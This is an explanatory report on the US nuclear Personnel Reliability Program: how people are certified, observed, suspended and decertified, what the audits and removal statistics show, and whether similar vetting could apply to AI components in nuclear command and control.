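# The US nuclear Personnel Reliability Program as a model for vetting AI components

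## Why nuclear forces vet people, and where AI enters

The Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) is the US Defense Department's system for deciding who may work with nuclear weapons. Commanders certify people for nuclear duties, keep evaluating them while they hold those duties, and remove those who fall short. The program has covered launch officers, bomber crews, weapons technicians, storage staff, and people who work on the communications equipment that would carry a nuclear order. Defense planners are now considering machine-learning software for parts of the same work, mostly in warning, planning and maintenance. Whether such software should face anything like the same scrutiny is an open question, and the PRP is an obvious place to start looking for an answer.

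The program has shrunk. It covered an average of 112,000 people a year from 1975 to 1984, according to *Sources of Human Instability in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (Abrams, 1986). A GAO audit for Congress, *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2017), reported that 10,603 people held PRP certification at the end of 2016. Another 36,464 Air Force security personnel were in a separate program, Arming and Use of Force, which is based on the service's standards for carrying firearms.

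### What can go wrong when people handle nuclear weapons

The Defense Department directive that governed the PRP in the early 1980s listed the events the program was supposed to prevent: loss or theft of a weapon, sabotage, unauthorized use or destruction, and accidental damage. Theft and sabotage require bad intentions, but a well-meaning person who is tired can lose a weapon or damage one by accident.

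Nuclear duty is tiring. Missile crews in the 1980s spent up to a year of a four-year tour in underground launch centers, where little happened. Submarine crews worked an 18-hour cycle, six hours on and twelve off, which the human body clock cannot follow. Abrams reports high rates of insomnia, emotional disturbance and impaired coordination among them. He thought the ordinary loss of efficiency and judgment from drink, drugs or mental illness was a far bigger problem than a lone serviceman running amok at the controls.

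Deliberate harm does happen, and it tends to come from insiders, people who can misuse their authorized access. John Walker, a Navy petty officer who served as a communications specialist on a Polaris missile submarine, was in the PRP. He led a ring that sold classified documents to the Soviet Union from 1968 on.

Vetting people matters partly because hardware alone cannot keep a weapon from going off. Electronic locks called permissive action links block the use of a weapon until someone enters the right code. In 1986 the Navy had none on its submarine-launched missiles, so a captain and several officers could decide to launch without authorization from above. The Navy said at least 30 crew members had to cooperate to fire a missile, but critics put the number lower. Land-based missiles had tighter controls. Four officers in two launch capsules each had to decide to launch, and officers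 in any other capsule in the squadron could send a command to stop it.

Those details are forty years old, but the limits of a lock do not depend on them. Anyone who holds the code can use the weapon, and Abrams expected that in a crisis commanders would release codes for shorter-range weapons early to avoid losing time. A lock also cannot stop a clerk from selling documents or a technician from botching a repair. Even the two-person rule, which forbids anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon or a critical component, works only if each person would recognize a wrong act by the other and do something about it.

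In 1957 and 1958 the Air Force engaged a group of psychologists, psychiatrists and specialists in personnel and accident prevention to study human fallibility and nuclear safeguards. According to Abrams, who relies on a 1970 work by Larus, the group concluded that good screening might make an unauthorized launch less likely, but that no screening could safeguard every act involving a nuclear weapon, because people are fallible. This limit is easy to forget once a program starts certifying people.

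Another reason to vet people is that they catch the machines' mistakes. On June 3 and June 6, 1980, a bad computer chip set off false alerts in the US missile warning system. Officers in the control room judged the warnings false, and nothing further happened. A force that depends on officers for this judgment has good reason to check whether they are sober, rested and mentally stable.

### The command system and its five functions

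The 1980 alerts arose in what the military now calls nuclear command, control and communications (NC3): the sensors, networks, procedures and people that warn of attack and carry nuclear orders. Its purpose is to keep the President connected to the nuclear forces. GAO lists five functions that NC3 systems support:

- Force management: assigning, training, deploying, maintaining and supplying the nuclear forces.
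- Planning: drawing up and revising plans for the use of nuclear weapons, and other options.
- Situation monitoring: collecting, assessing and passing on information about friendly and adversary forces, possible targets and events in the world.
- Decision making: the assessment, review and consultation that take place when leaders consider using or moving nuclear weapons.
- Force direction: carrying out decisions to execute or terminate a strike, or to destroy or disable weapons.

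Each of these tasks relies on many machines. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, writes that the Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, and many ordinary military sensors and networks feed into them.

### Where AI is in use or under discussion

For most of the five functions, someone has proposed a use for AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin describes a range of uses. At one extreme is the launch decision, where he considers using AI absurd and says nobody has seriously proposed it. At the other is autocomplete in the word processors staff use to write reports. In between, he finds four plausible uses. AI could predict when parts in missiles and aircraft are about to fail, so that crews can replace them in time. It could help with planning before a conflict, for example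 by finding the best flight path for a cruise missile. It could combine data from many sensors to detect an incoming air attack, and it could suggest courses of action to commanders before and during a war. Lin also proposes using AI within the PRP, to sift the large flow of records on certified people and flag items for a human reviewer.

The idea of using AI in attack warning dates back to at least 2019. *Machine Learning Systems in Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Architecture* (Falcone, 2019), a thesis by a US Navy lieutenant, proposed image-recognition software to pick out false positives in sensor data before they could start a crisis. False positives here are harmless events that look like an attack.

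Public sources disagree about how much of this is already in service. In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state, including the United States, intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems. *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, an undated policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, reports that simpler forms of AI are already used in parts of NC3, including early-warning sensors, and that decision-support tools may follow. It names no specific systems. The disagreement is probably due in part to definitions, since some writers call a simple statistical filter inside a radar AI and others call it signal processing. The rest is due to secrecy, as Lin notes that the public does not know how any country uses AI for any specific purpose in nuclear command and control.

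The two accounts agree more than they seem to, because Shanahan worries mainly about indirect routes. An analyst might use a language model to summarize intelligence, or a computer-vision system might label objects in satellite images for some conventional purpose. The result then shapes an assessment that reaches the President's advisers, and the people who handle it along the way may not know that AI was involved. Shanahan thinks this kind of influence is all but certain.

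The proposed uses also differ considerably in risk. Lin regards an application as safer when mistakes do little harm, people have time to review the output, the output can be checked against a known right answer, and the rest of the system can work without the AI. Predictive maintenance meets most of these conditions. Missile-attack warning does badly because people have little time to review the output, a mistake could be catastrophic, and there are no past nuclear missile attacks to check the output against.

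Lin's example is the false alarm of November 1979, when a training tape was somehow loaded into a working US warning computer. A realistic training tape supplies the same sensor data as a real attack, so Lin thinks an AI integrating all the sensor data would almost certainly have reported a real attack. Only someone who could look beyond the sensors could see the error. A designer could answer this thought experiment by giving the AI more information, such as the exercise schedule. That would address the 1979 failure, but the next failure may depend on other context that nobody thought to supply.

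### What US law and policy require

American officials have consistently said that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. President Biden and President Xi of China agreed on this in November 2024, though the agreement is not binding. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which directs the nuclear forces, told a Senate subcommittee that the command would use AI to speed up decision-making, but that "AI will remain subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans."

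The written commitments vary in how far they reach:

| Text | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Executive policy | A human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the President's decisions on nuclear use |
| Defense authorization act for fiscal 2025, section 1638 | Law, as a statement of policy | AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in executing the President's decisions |
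| Senate committee draft of the fiscal 2027 act | Bill | No use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon |

The act for fiscal 2026 dealt with AI more generally. It has a subtitle on the subject, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act, many of which aim to speed up adoption. One provision creates an AI Futures Steering Committee, through which senior Pentagon officials are to make policy on evaluating AI.

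The 2027 draft goes further. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished it on June 10, 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Besides the ban on AI launch decisions, it would require that operators be able to supervise autonomous and AI-enabled systems and shut them down, and it would set up a repository for failures and near misses. A separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would ban AI from nuclear targeting, but the committee's draft would not. The Pentagon office that would have to check whether the systems work in realistic conditions faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. By mid-October the full House had passed its own version of the defense bill, while the Senate's had cleared only the committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*,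 2026).

A model that sorts warning data helps to inform a launch decision rather than carry it out. Of the three texts in the table, only the 2022 review mentions informing decisions, and a later administration can replace that policy. Lin also finds the review's scope unclear. He imagines a fully automated chain that starts with satellite data and ends with a confident recommendation to the President. A human would technically still be in the loop, but would know only what the machine had reported. People are also prone to automation bias, the habit of deferring to a computer's conclusions, and are unlikely to overcome it during a few minutes of extreme stress.

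### How a machine-learning model differs from ordinary software

Suppose engineers want a program that spots missile launches in infrared satellite images. They would ordinarily write a rule to flag any heat source that is brighter than a set level and climbs along a certain kind of path. If the program raises a false alarm, an engineer can go through the instructions and find the condition that triggered it. But the program can handle only situations its designers thought of, and Falcone doubts that anyone could write enough rules for something as complicated as war.

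A machine learning model learns from examples instead of following a rule that someone wrote. Engineers collect many satellite images, label each one "launch" or "no launch", and run a training procedure that adjusts a very large set of internal numbers, called parameters, until the model's answers match the labels as closely as possible. The model then applies those parameters to images it has not seen before. Everything it has learned is in the parameters, and Lin points out that people generally cannot turn them back into rules that make sense by inspecting them. Language models such as the one behind ChatGPT are trained in a similar way, on text instead of images.

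Engineers can check an ordinary program's code line by line against its specification, a document that sets out what the program should do in each case. Even so, Abrams warned in 1986 that early-warning programs might be too complex for anyone to test fully. For a trained model, engineers can specify the task and the accuracy they want, but they cannot determine from the specification or the parameters how the model will respond to an image unlike those in its training data. To find out, they have to test the model and observe it in use.

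### Person, equipment, or both

An AI component here means a machine-learning model, together with its settings and surrounding software, that does one job within a larger system. If a component took over part of a PRP-certified warning officer's job, the military could vet the component as it vets the officer, certify it as it certifies a radar, or do both.

The Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) exists because nobody can check everything a warning officer might do. The military therefore looks for trustworthiness, meaning the motives, honesty and commitments that justify relying on someone where checking is impossible. The case for vetting an AI component like a person starts with the same problem, since nobody can check in advance everything a trained model might do. The PRP offers an existing model for this, with continued observation and a named official who can take the component off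 duty.

The case for certifying an AI component like equipment is that it has no debts, drinking habit or grudge against its commander, and engineers can run it through thousands of test cases, far more than an officer would tolerate. They need to establish reliability in the engineering sense, meaning that the component performs a required function consistently under stated conditions, and the armed forces have long experience of testing for that.

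Supporters of using both certification and continued evaluation can point out that the two detect different faults. A certification test covers the conditions its designers foresaw, while continued evaluation may catch faults that appear only in service. The Senate committee's draft already includes elements of both for military AI in general, with test criteria for a system before it enters service and a record of its failures and near misses afterwards.

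## How the program certifies, watches and removes people

Three documents set the rules for an Air Force officer with nuclear duties. The Department of Defense's instruction, *DoD Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Assurance* (2016), establishes the policy, and the department's manual, *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), gives the procedures. The Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (2024) reprints that manual and adds Air Force requirements.

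The instruction and the Defense Department manual both appear to still be in force. The manual's latest change, in May 2022, updated only references and office names. GlobalSpec's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2022), an entry in a catalogue of technical standards, still listed that version as current in June 2026. ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025), a guide for people with security clearances, also relies on the manual. The instruction, whose newest version GlobalSpec dates to October 2019, was on the Defense Department's public list in October 2025.

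### Critical and controlled positions

People enter the PRP because of the job they hold. Each unit labels its nuclear posts either critical or controlled, and must keep the number of posts to the minimum the mission needs. Certifying officials review the list every year.

Whether a position is critical or controlled depends largely on access and technical knowledge. Access is the opportunity to tamper with a nuclear weapon, one of its critical components, or the codes and devices that control its use. Technical knowledge is knowing enough to do something harmful, such as arming a weapon or degrading its performance, in a way that normal monitoring could miss. People hold critical positions if they have both, can directly or indirectly cause a launch, handle launch codes, or prepare targeting material. People who have access but lack the technical knowledge hold controlled positions, as do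 armed guards and those who control entry to weapons areas.

A missile crew member therefore holds a critical position, and a crane operator who moves weapons holds a controlled one. A cook at the same base is outside the program, and so is an electrician who works beside a weapon under escort, provided the certified escorts could recognize an unauthorized act. Critical and controlled positions have the same reliability standards, but a critical position requires eligibility for a Top Secret clearance, while a controlled position requires eligibility only for Secret.

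### From nomination to certification

Suppose the Air Force picks Lieutenant Dana Reyes, a fictional officer, for a missile crew. She just received her commission through a university officer-training program and has never had a nuclear job.

Screening starts before she leaves for training. The commander of her university unit checks her against the full PRP standards and consults her future commander about anything doubtful. The Air Force calls this administrative qualification and allows 60 calendar days for it after notifying her of the assignment. Until she reports to the missile base, her old unit must keep monitoring her and pass on anything that might affect her reliability.

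At the missile base, the certifying official, usually Reyes's squadron commander, makes the decision. Under the Department of Defense manual, the commander is "exclusively accountable" for judging fitness for duty and is expected to have enough personal contact with each certified person to keep that judgment up to date. A reviewing official, at a higher level of command, certifies the certifying official and must approve any decertification. A competent medical authority, who may be a doctor, a nurse practitioner or a physician assistant with PRP training, decides which medical facts bear on Reyes's suitability, and the certifying official decides what to do about them.

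People outside the unit carry out the background investigation. Reyes fills in a long security questionnaire, federal investigators check her record, and a central office decides whether she is eligible for a Top Secret clearance. Her commander, who can read the results of the investigation, confirms that her eligibility is current.

Medical staff at the base then review all of her health records, including dental and mental health. If the records don't contain enough information to support a decision, the medical authority evaluates her directly. The medical authority may describe a sensitive condition in general terms, but must tell the commander enough to make an informed decision.

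The commander reviews the candidate's personnel file and any information the base has about her conduct, then interviews her in person. The interview cannot be part of a routine welcome briefing. During the interview, the commander explains the standards and the candidate's duty to report problems, and assesses her suitability.

Reyes also takes a drug test. The Department of the Air Force allows the test up to 30 duty days before or after her first certification, so she could be on duty before the result comes back.

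Finally, she has to show that she can learn the job. The manual calls for "potential for technical proficiency" before certification, whereas the instruction requires full qualification in the position. These requirements are consistent if a newly certified officer may not perform the duty unsupervised until she has qualified, though neither document explains this. If satisfied on all counts, the commander signs the certification form, and no second signature is needed.

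These steps put into practice the nine essential elements of the Department of Defense instruction:

1. US citizenship.
2. A security clearance, with a reinvestigation every five years.
3. Full qualification in the nuclear duty position.
4. Verification of reliability by the certifying official before assignment.
5. Continuous evaluation.
6. A medical evaluation.
7. A review of the personnel file.
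8. A personal interview with the certifying official.
9. A set of personal qualifying criteria.

The ninth element requires most of the difficult judgments. Reyes has to be dependable, alert, good at her job, and able to adapt to changing conditions and emergencies. She also needs emotional stability, integrity, sound judgment, good social adjustment, allegiance to the United States, and a positive attitude toward nuclear duty. Drug testing comes from the manual rather than the nine elements.

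### Interim certification and the two-person rule

If the unit needs Reyes before her Top Secret investigation is complete, her commander can grant interim certification. The Air Force requires her to already hold clearance eligibility at Secret level or above that is no more than five years old. The new investigation must be under way, and she must meet every other PRP requirement. Her commander and the base's information protection office also read her security questionnaire and decide whether the risk is acceptable. The Defense Department manual permits interim certification for controlled posts too, but the Air Force does not.

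A person with interim certification has a marked badge, and her supervisors and the guards at weapons areas must know that her certification is interim. She may not form a two-person team with someone else whose certification is interim.

The manual gives no reason for the ban on pairing two people with interim certification, but one follows from the two-person rule, which works only if at least one member of the team is willing to stop the other. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 100 people with interim certification has a serious problem that the full investigation would uncover, and that one in 1,000 fully certified people has such a problem despite the investigation. The chance that both members have a serious problem is then 1 in 10,000 for a team with two interim members, and 1 in 100,000 if one of them is fully certified.

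This arithmetic assumes that the two people's problems are unrelated. If a foreign intelligence service had recruited both of them, the risk for an all-interim team would be much higher, because neither person would have had the check that might have exposed them. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when one cause makes several separate safeguards fail together. Two copies of the same AI model would be an extreme case, because they would share any fault in the model, and using one to check the other would give little protection against that fault.

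### Continuing evaluation

Once Reyes is certified, her commander must observe her behavior and performance on a "frequent and consistent" basis. This is hard with a missile officer, who spends her shifts underground with a crew partner, so the manual counts reports from peers as part of the observation. Taken together, the observations must be detailed enough for a thorough evaluation. They also cover her life off duty. To be certified, she must agree to let officials see her medical, police and employment records and her credit reports.

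Reyes must report anything about herself or another certified person that might affect reliability. Under Air Force rules, she must tell medical staff she is in the PRP before they treat her, and tell her unit about any outside treatment that might affect her reliability, including mental health care and video appointments. If she fails to report, the commander may take that as a reason to doubt her.

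Suppose a dentist prescribes Reyes a narcotic painkiller after an operation. If the medical authority thinks the drug could impair her ability to make critical decisions, the commander must be told immediately, before her next shift. The commander can take her off nuclear duty while she is on the drug and put her back afterwards, and this need not imply a lasting problem.

The manual lets a certified person who is sexually assaulted report the assault confidentially. The person must still tell the medical authority about any effect on their ability to do the job safely, and the medical authority can recommend suspension to the commander without revealing the assault.

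Long absences interrupt observation. If Reyes spends more than 60 calendar days on leave or deployment where nobody can evaluate her for the program, the base reviews her medical and personnel records for that period once she returns. Her commander interviews her again before she resumes nuclear duty, but she does not need a new certification.

Certified Air Force personnel in uniform also take a drug test every calendar year. The Defense Department manual requires a reinvestigation every five years. The Air Force now carries this out through continuous vetting, which checks records automatically, and a new security questionnaire every five years. People in designated command-and-control posts are also subject to random polygraph examinations on counterintelligence matters. These posts include those with access to both the codes that authenticate a nuclear order and the means of sending it.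 Reyes would face the examinations only if her post had that designation.

### Suspension, decertification and reinstatement

Eighteen months after Reyes starts the job, police arrest her for drunk driving. She and any certified colleague who knows about the arrest must report it. The manual requires at least a suspension for an alcohol-related incident. A suspension removes her from nuclear duty without starting decertification. Only the certifying official can order one, though other people can recommend it. Suspected suicidal behavior also leads to suspension, pending a mental health assessment.

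The commander has to tell Reyes and her supervisor why she is suspended. The suspension can last up to three months, and the commander can extend it three months at a time, up to a total of one year. The Air Force lets the commander end it at any point if the problem is resolved. If the problem remains, the commander must complete the decertification before the year ends.

Suppose a doctor diagnoses Reyes with alcohol use disorder and prescribes a treatment program. If she completes it, shows a lasting change and gets a good prognosis, she can return to duty. If she stops attending, her commander must decertify her. The commander then has 15 work days to give her the reasons in writing and tell her that the reviewing official will look at the case. The reviewing official can ask her, the commander or medical staff for more information, and has 15 work days to notify her of the outcome. If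 the reviewing official agrees with the commander, Reyes leaves her post and the decertification goes on her permanent record. If not, the Air Force destroys the case file.

Dropping out of treatment is one of six grounds that the Department of Defense manual makes mandatory. A commander must remove a certified person, or refuse a candidate, in any of these cases:

- The person has a diagnosis of alcohol use disorder and fails the prescribed treatment or does not take part in it.
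- The person has grown, processed, manufactured, trafficked or sold illegal drugs, including cannabis.
- The person has ever used a drug that could cause flashbacks.
- The person has a diagnosis of severe substance use disorder.
- The person has lost their security clearance.
- The certifying official has lost confidence in the person's reliability.

The Department of the Air Force adds a seventh ground, a positive drug test that an investigation has substantiated. The Defense Department manual lets a commander excuse drug misuse that was isolated or long ago, and it forbids the services to add their own PRP requirements. The Air Force may regard its rule as part of the drug-testing program that every service must run, but the rule still reduces the commander's discretion.

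Removal is officially not a punishment. The instruction forbids using decertification as a basis for discipline, and notes that someone unsuitable for nuclear work may do well elsewhere. The Air Force also tells commanders not to decertify people merely to avoid risk. Reyes might still see the loss of her job and a permanent entry in her record as punishment.

Decertification can be reversed. Reyes's commander or the reviewing official can request reinstatement once the reason for her removal no longer exists, and the Air Force also lets her ask for reconsideration herself. In her case, she would first need to complete intensive outpatient treatment or a higher level of care, then strictly follow an aftercare program for a year. She would also need a psychological evaluation with a favorable prognosis. The request goes up the chain of command to Air Force headquarters. If headquarters approves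 it, she goes through the initial screening again.

### Four tests under one name

The instruction defines reliability as a mix of integrity, trustworthiness, emotional stability, professional competence and loyalty to the United States. This is much broader than reliability in the engineering sense, which is only about consistent performance. In practice the PRP puts four different tests to Reyes:

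| Test | Question about Reyes | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Can she do the job? | Position qualification, performance on duty |
| Present fitness | Is she in a state to do it now? | Medical notifications, drug tests, observation |
| Character | Is she honest, stable and dependable when nobody is checking? | Personnel file, interview, police and credit records, reports from peers |
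| Allegiance | Is she loyal to the United States? | Citizenship, background investigation, polygraphs for some posts |

Passing one of these tests is weak evidence of passing the others. A painkiller can make a skilled and loyal officer unfit for a day. John Walker, a Navy communications specialist, held a certified job for years while failing on allegiance, because he was spying for the Soviet Union.

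The test results also go out of date at different speeds. Skill fades slowly, so occasional checks are enough, but a person can become unfit between one shift and the next. The rules therefore require immediate notification of medication and illness, but a new security questionnaire only every five years. It is harder to judge how long an assessment of character or allegiance stays valid. These traits may change slowly, but a commander can observe them only indirectly, and a person with something to hide has good reason to appear trustworthy.

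For an AI component, competence is the easiest of the four to test. Fitness roughly corresponds to whether the component still works normally on its current inputs. It is less clear what character would mean for a model or how anyone would check it. Allegiance in the ordinary sense may apply only to the people who build and maintain the component. A program that borrowed the PRP's single label of "reliable" could easily certify a component on competence alone and leave users believing it had passed the other three tests.

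### The whole person

Apart from the mandatory grounds, the certifying official decides by making what the manual calls "an overall common sense judgment." Commanders are supposed to consider the whole person. The manual lists nine areas for them to examine: personal conduct, mental and emotional disorders, finances, crime, drugs, alcohol, sexual harassment and assault, security violations, and misuse of computer systems. For each area, it lists facts that should worry a commander and others that might ease the concern.

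Suppose Reyes's trouble had been debt instead of drinking. Her unpaid bills would count against her, because the manual warns that someone in financial difficulty may turn to crime for money. It would count in her favor if the debts came from a divorce or a medical emergency, or if she had started to repay them. The manual has no scoring system or threshold, so two commanders could reach opposite decisions on the same file and both be following the rules.

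Some criteria are even looser. "Poor attitude or lack of motivation" is listed as a worrying sign under mental and emotional disorders, though many people who dislike their jobs have no such disorder. Loss of confidence appears both among the facts a commander should weigh under personal conduct and among the mandatory grounds for removal. Even as a mandatory ground, it leaves removal to the commander's discretion, because it depends on whether the commander still has confidence in the person.

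There is a good case for this much discretion. A fixed rule on debt would remove officers who had merely been unlucky, and no list could cover every combination of small warning signs that might worry someone who sees Reyes regularly. The loss-of-confidence ground also lets a commander act on a well-founded suspicion without proving misconduct, because waiting for proof could be a serious mistake when the possible harm involves a nuclear weapon. A similar power might be useful when an AI component starts to behave oddly, since engineers may not be able to explain the behavior for some time.

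The drawback is that the outcome depends heavily on the individual commander. The rules guard against this mainly when someone is removed. A commander who wants to decertify Reyes has to give written reasons and persuade a reviewing official, who is responsible for keeping standards uniform. The services also report their decertifications to the Pentagon each year, by cause. A commander who keeps a doubtful officer faces no comparable review, although inspectors may question the decision later. Because the commander also has to keep the missile crews staffed, he or she may be tempted to give that officer the benefit of the doubt.

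## What decertification figures and audits show

Some commanders have kept people on nuclear duty whom they knew to be unfit, because they had nobody to replace them. Abrams describes an Air Force major who in 1969 let three men keep working in nuclear weapons security although he knew they had dangerous psychiatric problems. One of them allegedly lost control on the base while carrying a loaded carbine. The major testified that he was understaffed. At an Army nuclear missile site, a company commander for three months ignored a subordinate's request for a drug detection program. He knew he was unlikely to get replacements for soldiers in the PRP, and he did nothing until some of his men were arrested for drug possession.

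Most of what the public knows about how well the program works comes from decertification figures and a series of audits and reviews. The figures don't include people whom commanders keep on duty.

### Decertifications from 1975 to 1984

According to the Defense Department's annual figures, compiled by Abrams, commanders decertified 51,199 people between 1975 and 1984. That is about 5,100 a year out of an average of 112,000, or slightly under 5 percent.

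| Reason for decertification | All services, 1975–84 | Air Force, 1977–83 |
|---|---|---|
| Drug abuse | 33% | 26% |
| Alcohol abuse | 9% | 11% |
| Psychological, behavioral or physical traits | 22% | 22% |
| Other grounds (the remainder) | 36% | 41% |

The other grounds in the rules of the time included negligence, criminal convictions and poor attitude.

Most people stayed in the program for more than a year, so each person's chance of eventually losing certification was higher than 5 percent. An average of 112,000 people over ten years makes 1.12 million person-years. If everyone served four years, about 280,000 people passed through the program, and the 51,199 decertifications equal 18 percent of that number. Abrams gives 14 percent for three years of service and 9 percent for two.

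He found these numbers disturbing and concluded that many unstable people must be handling nuclear weapons at any one time. However, drug use was so common in the armed forces that even a strict program would have removed many people for it. In a 1980 Defense Department survey, 27 percent of respondents said they had used drugs in the previous month. The program also missed some users. A married couple who sold marijuana in an Army nuclear missile battalion said that 125 others in the unit used drugs. Twenty-three of those were in the PRP and stayed in it because there was no hard evidence against them.

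### What a 5 percent removal rate can mean

The removal rate depends on how many certified people are unfit, how many of those the commanders detect, and how many sound people they remove by mistake (false positives). If *u* is the share of people who are unfit, *d* the share of unfit people whom commanders detect, and *f* the share of sound people whom they wrongly remove, then:

removal rate = *u* × *d* + (1 − *u*) × *f*

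The published figures give only the left side of this equation. Very different programs could produce the same 5 percent, as these invented figures for a force of 1,000 people show:

| Program | Unfit people | Unfit people removed | Sound people removed | Unfit people left on duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good detection | 50 | 45 | 5 | 5 |
| Bad screening, poor detection | 250 | 50 | 0 | 200 |
| Overcautious commanders | 10 | 10 | 40 | 0 |

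Suppose two programs each remove 50 people, but the first leaves five unfit people near nuclear weapons and the second leaves 200. A program can also have a careless entry check that lets in many unfit people and alert commanders who then find most of them. A change in the decertification rate is just as hard to interpret. A fall might mean that the services were recruiting better people, or that short-staffed commanders had stopped looking.

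Abrams suggested that commanders might be catching only "the most blatantly unstable or unlucky." A defender of the program could reply that some people become unfit after they are certified, which no entry check can prevent. Abrams himself cites a 1963 paper on the Navy, which reported that the most dangerous situations had involved people with no sign of psychiatric disturbance when first assigned.

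Choosing between these readings requires a second measurement that does not depend on a commander's suspicions. Random drug tests can provide one for drug use. If tests of a random sample suggest that 100 people in a unit use drugs, and the commander had already identified 20 of them, the commander was detecting about a fifth. No comparable test exists for poor judgment or disloyalty. In 1986, Abrams could find no independent evaluation of the PRP and could not tell whether the military had ever done one.

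### How inspections came to focus on paperwork

GAO's *Nuclear Personnel Reliability Program* (1992) reported that Defense Department officials were rewriting the program's governing directive to address four needs: formal training for monitors in how to obtain and weigh information on certified people, more specific screening criteria, more emphasis on peer reporting, and periodic reinvestigation. Officials evidently saw weaknesses in these areas, though GAO's summary doesn't show how serious they were. The current rules provide for peer reports and reinvestigation every five years, but the criteria still include "poor attitude".

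Twenty years later, the main complaint about the PRP was excess. In 2007 the Air Force moved nuclear weapons from Minot to Barksdale without authorization, and inspections of its nuclear units multiplied afterwards. A task force of the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the Secretary of Defense, examined those units in 2010 and 2012. Its second report, *Final Report of the Permanent Task Force on Nuclear Weapons Surety* (2013), found significant improvement in every problem area identified in 2010 except the PRP.

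The task force thought the PRP was critically important but objected to how the Air Force ran it. Inspectors concentrated on medical files and record keeping and largely ignored job performance. At one base they recorded a major finding because the red stickers that marked a person's status measured 1.5 inches instead of 2. The rules limited inspectors to looking back five years, but units reported being criticized for errors in much older records. Some certifications went back to a person's early years in high school, while an initial Top Secret clearance required only ten years of history.

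Many of these practices came from lower headquarters and individual units, which had added their own rules to the Air Force's. An airman who saw an off-base dentist for a routine filling was suspended from nuclear duty until medical staff cleared him, and his return could take three to five days. The Defense Science Board task force estimated that units that looked fully staffed on paper were probably 10 to 15 percent below standard because of these absences, rejected newcomers and slow certifications. Excessive caution may therefore have recreated the shortage that led the major to keep unfit men on duty in 1969.

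In 2014, after a cheating scandal among missile crews and other incidents, Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel ordered two more reviews. Retired General Larry Welch and Admiral John Harvey led the external one, *Independent Review of the Department of Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2014). They judged that the PRP as then practiced was "enormously wasteful" and "harmful" and that it "does not achieve its intended purpose."

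The reviewers found units suspending people for a broken finger or a sprained ankle, and during the routine five-year review of their clearances even when there was no reason for doubt. One medical officer, who supported four sites, required a complete review of every newcomer's records, even if the newcomer was already in the program. This could keep newcomers from useful work for six to eight weeks. Some people declared themselves stressed to get suspended and avoid unpleasant shifts, which their colleagues called "playing the card."

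Much of the effort also went to the wrong risk. In 2010, commanders and PRP monitors told the Defense Science Board task force that they worried far more about the strain of work, family and money than about the effects of a medicine, and people gave the same answer in 2014. The Department of Defense's independent reviewers recommended that inspectors stop auditing records and instead check whether a unit had a working process for informing its commander. They also wanted commanders to suspend people only for an actual cause, since a routine appointment shows only that a cause might exist.

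Pentagon officials carried out the other review, which remains classified. According to the Department of Defense's *Summary of DoD Internal Nuclear Enterprise Review*, they found "unduly burdensome, overly technical, and excessively risk-averse implementation" of the program.

The agreement among the three reports is weaker evidence than it looks. Welch both chaired the Defense Science Board task force and led the 2014 external review, so those two reports are not independent. All three teams relied heavily on interviews with people in the nuclear forces, who had good reason to resent the paperwork. The reviewers make a convincing case that the program was burdensome and annoying, but they did not measure how many unfit people it caught or missed, so some of the extra checks may have caught someone. The task force saw little evidence that the record audits were worth the enormous effort,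 but it did not show that they were useless.

### The shift to scenario questions

The reforms that followed gave commanders more discretion and reduced paperwork for inspectors. GAO reported in 2017 that the Defense Department had dropped a requirement for temporary decertification as soon as a commander received information that even appeared disqualifying. The Joint Staff, which supports the country's most senior military officers, lengthened the interval between inspections from 18 months to 24 and told inspectors to rely on observation, interviews and discussion of scenarios.

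Under the old method, inspectors went through hundreds of personnel and medical files and second-guessed the decisions in them. They could fault a commander over someone who had done the job without trouble after a routine eye examination, and cited staff for using the wrong color of ink on a form. One person's mistake could result in an unsatisfactory rating for a whole missile wing or submarine.

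Air Force inspectors now question a squadron's staff first, and open the records only if the answers show that people do not know the procedure. An inspector might describe a case like Lieutenant Reyes's painkiller prescription and ask who has to tell whom, and how quickly.

Unlike a records review, scenario questions test understanding. But people who know the right procedure may still not follow it, which the records might show. Navy inspectors use scenarios and also check a sample of health records from people recently certified or reinstated, to help judge whether the new approach works. Combining the methods seems the better design. Officials at one Air Force wing told GAO that people had become more comfortable disclosing problems and mistakes since the change, though this is one wing's impression after one inspection.

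The reforms also changed who counts as a member of the program. In 2016 the Air Force moved its guards out of the PRP and relied instead on its firearms standard, Arming and Use of Force. The program's fall to 10,603 people is therefore partly due to this reclassification. Adding everyone under the firearms standard brings the total to 47,067, but that includes guards at bases with no nuclear weapons. Decertification rates from before and after the change cover different groups, so comparing them would be misleading.

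### The 2016 re-review of guards

Before it applied the new firearms standard, the Air Force required guards whom the PRP had already excluded to regain eligibility for the program. Some had been decertified after serving in the PRP, and others had been disqualified before entering it. According to GAO, the Air Force reviewed 3,167 of these guards in early 2016 and found 2,628, or 83 percent, eligible. The other 539 had to retrain for a different job or leave the service.

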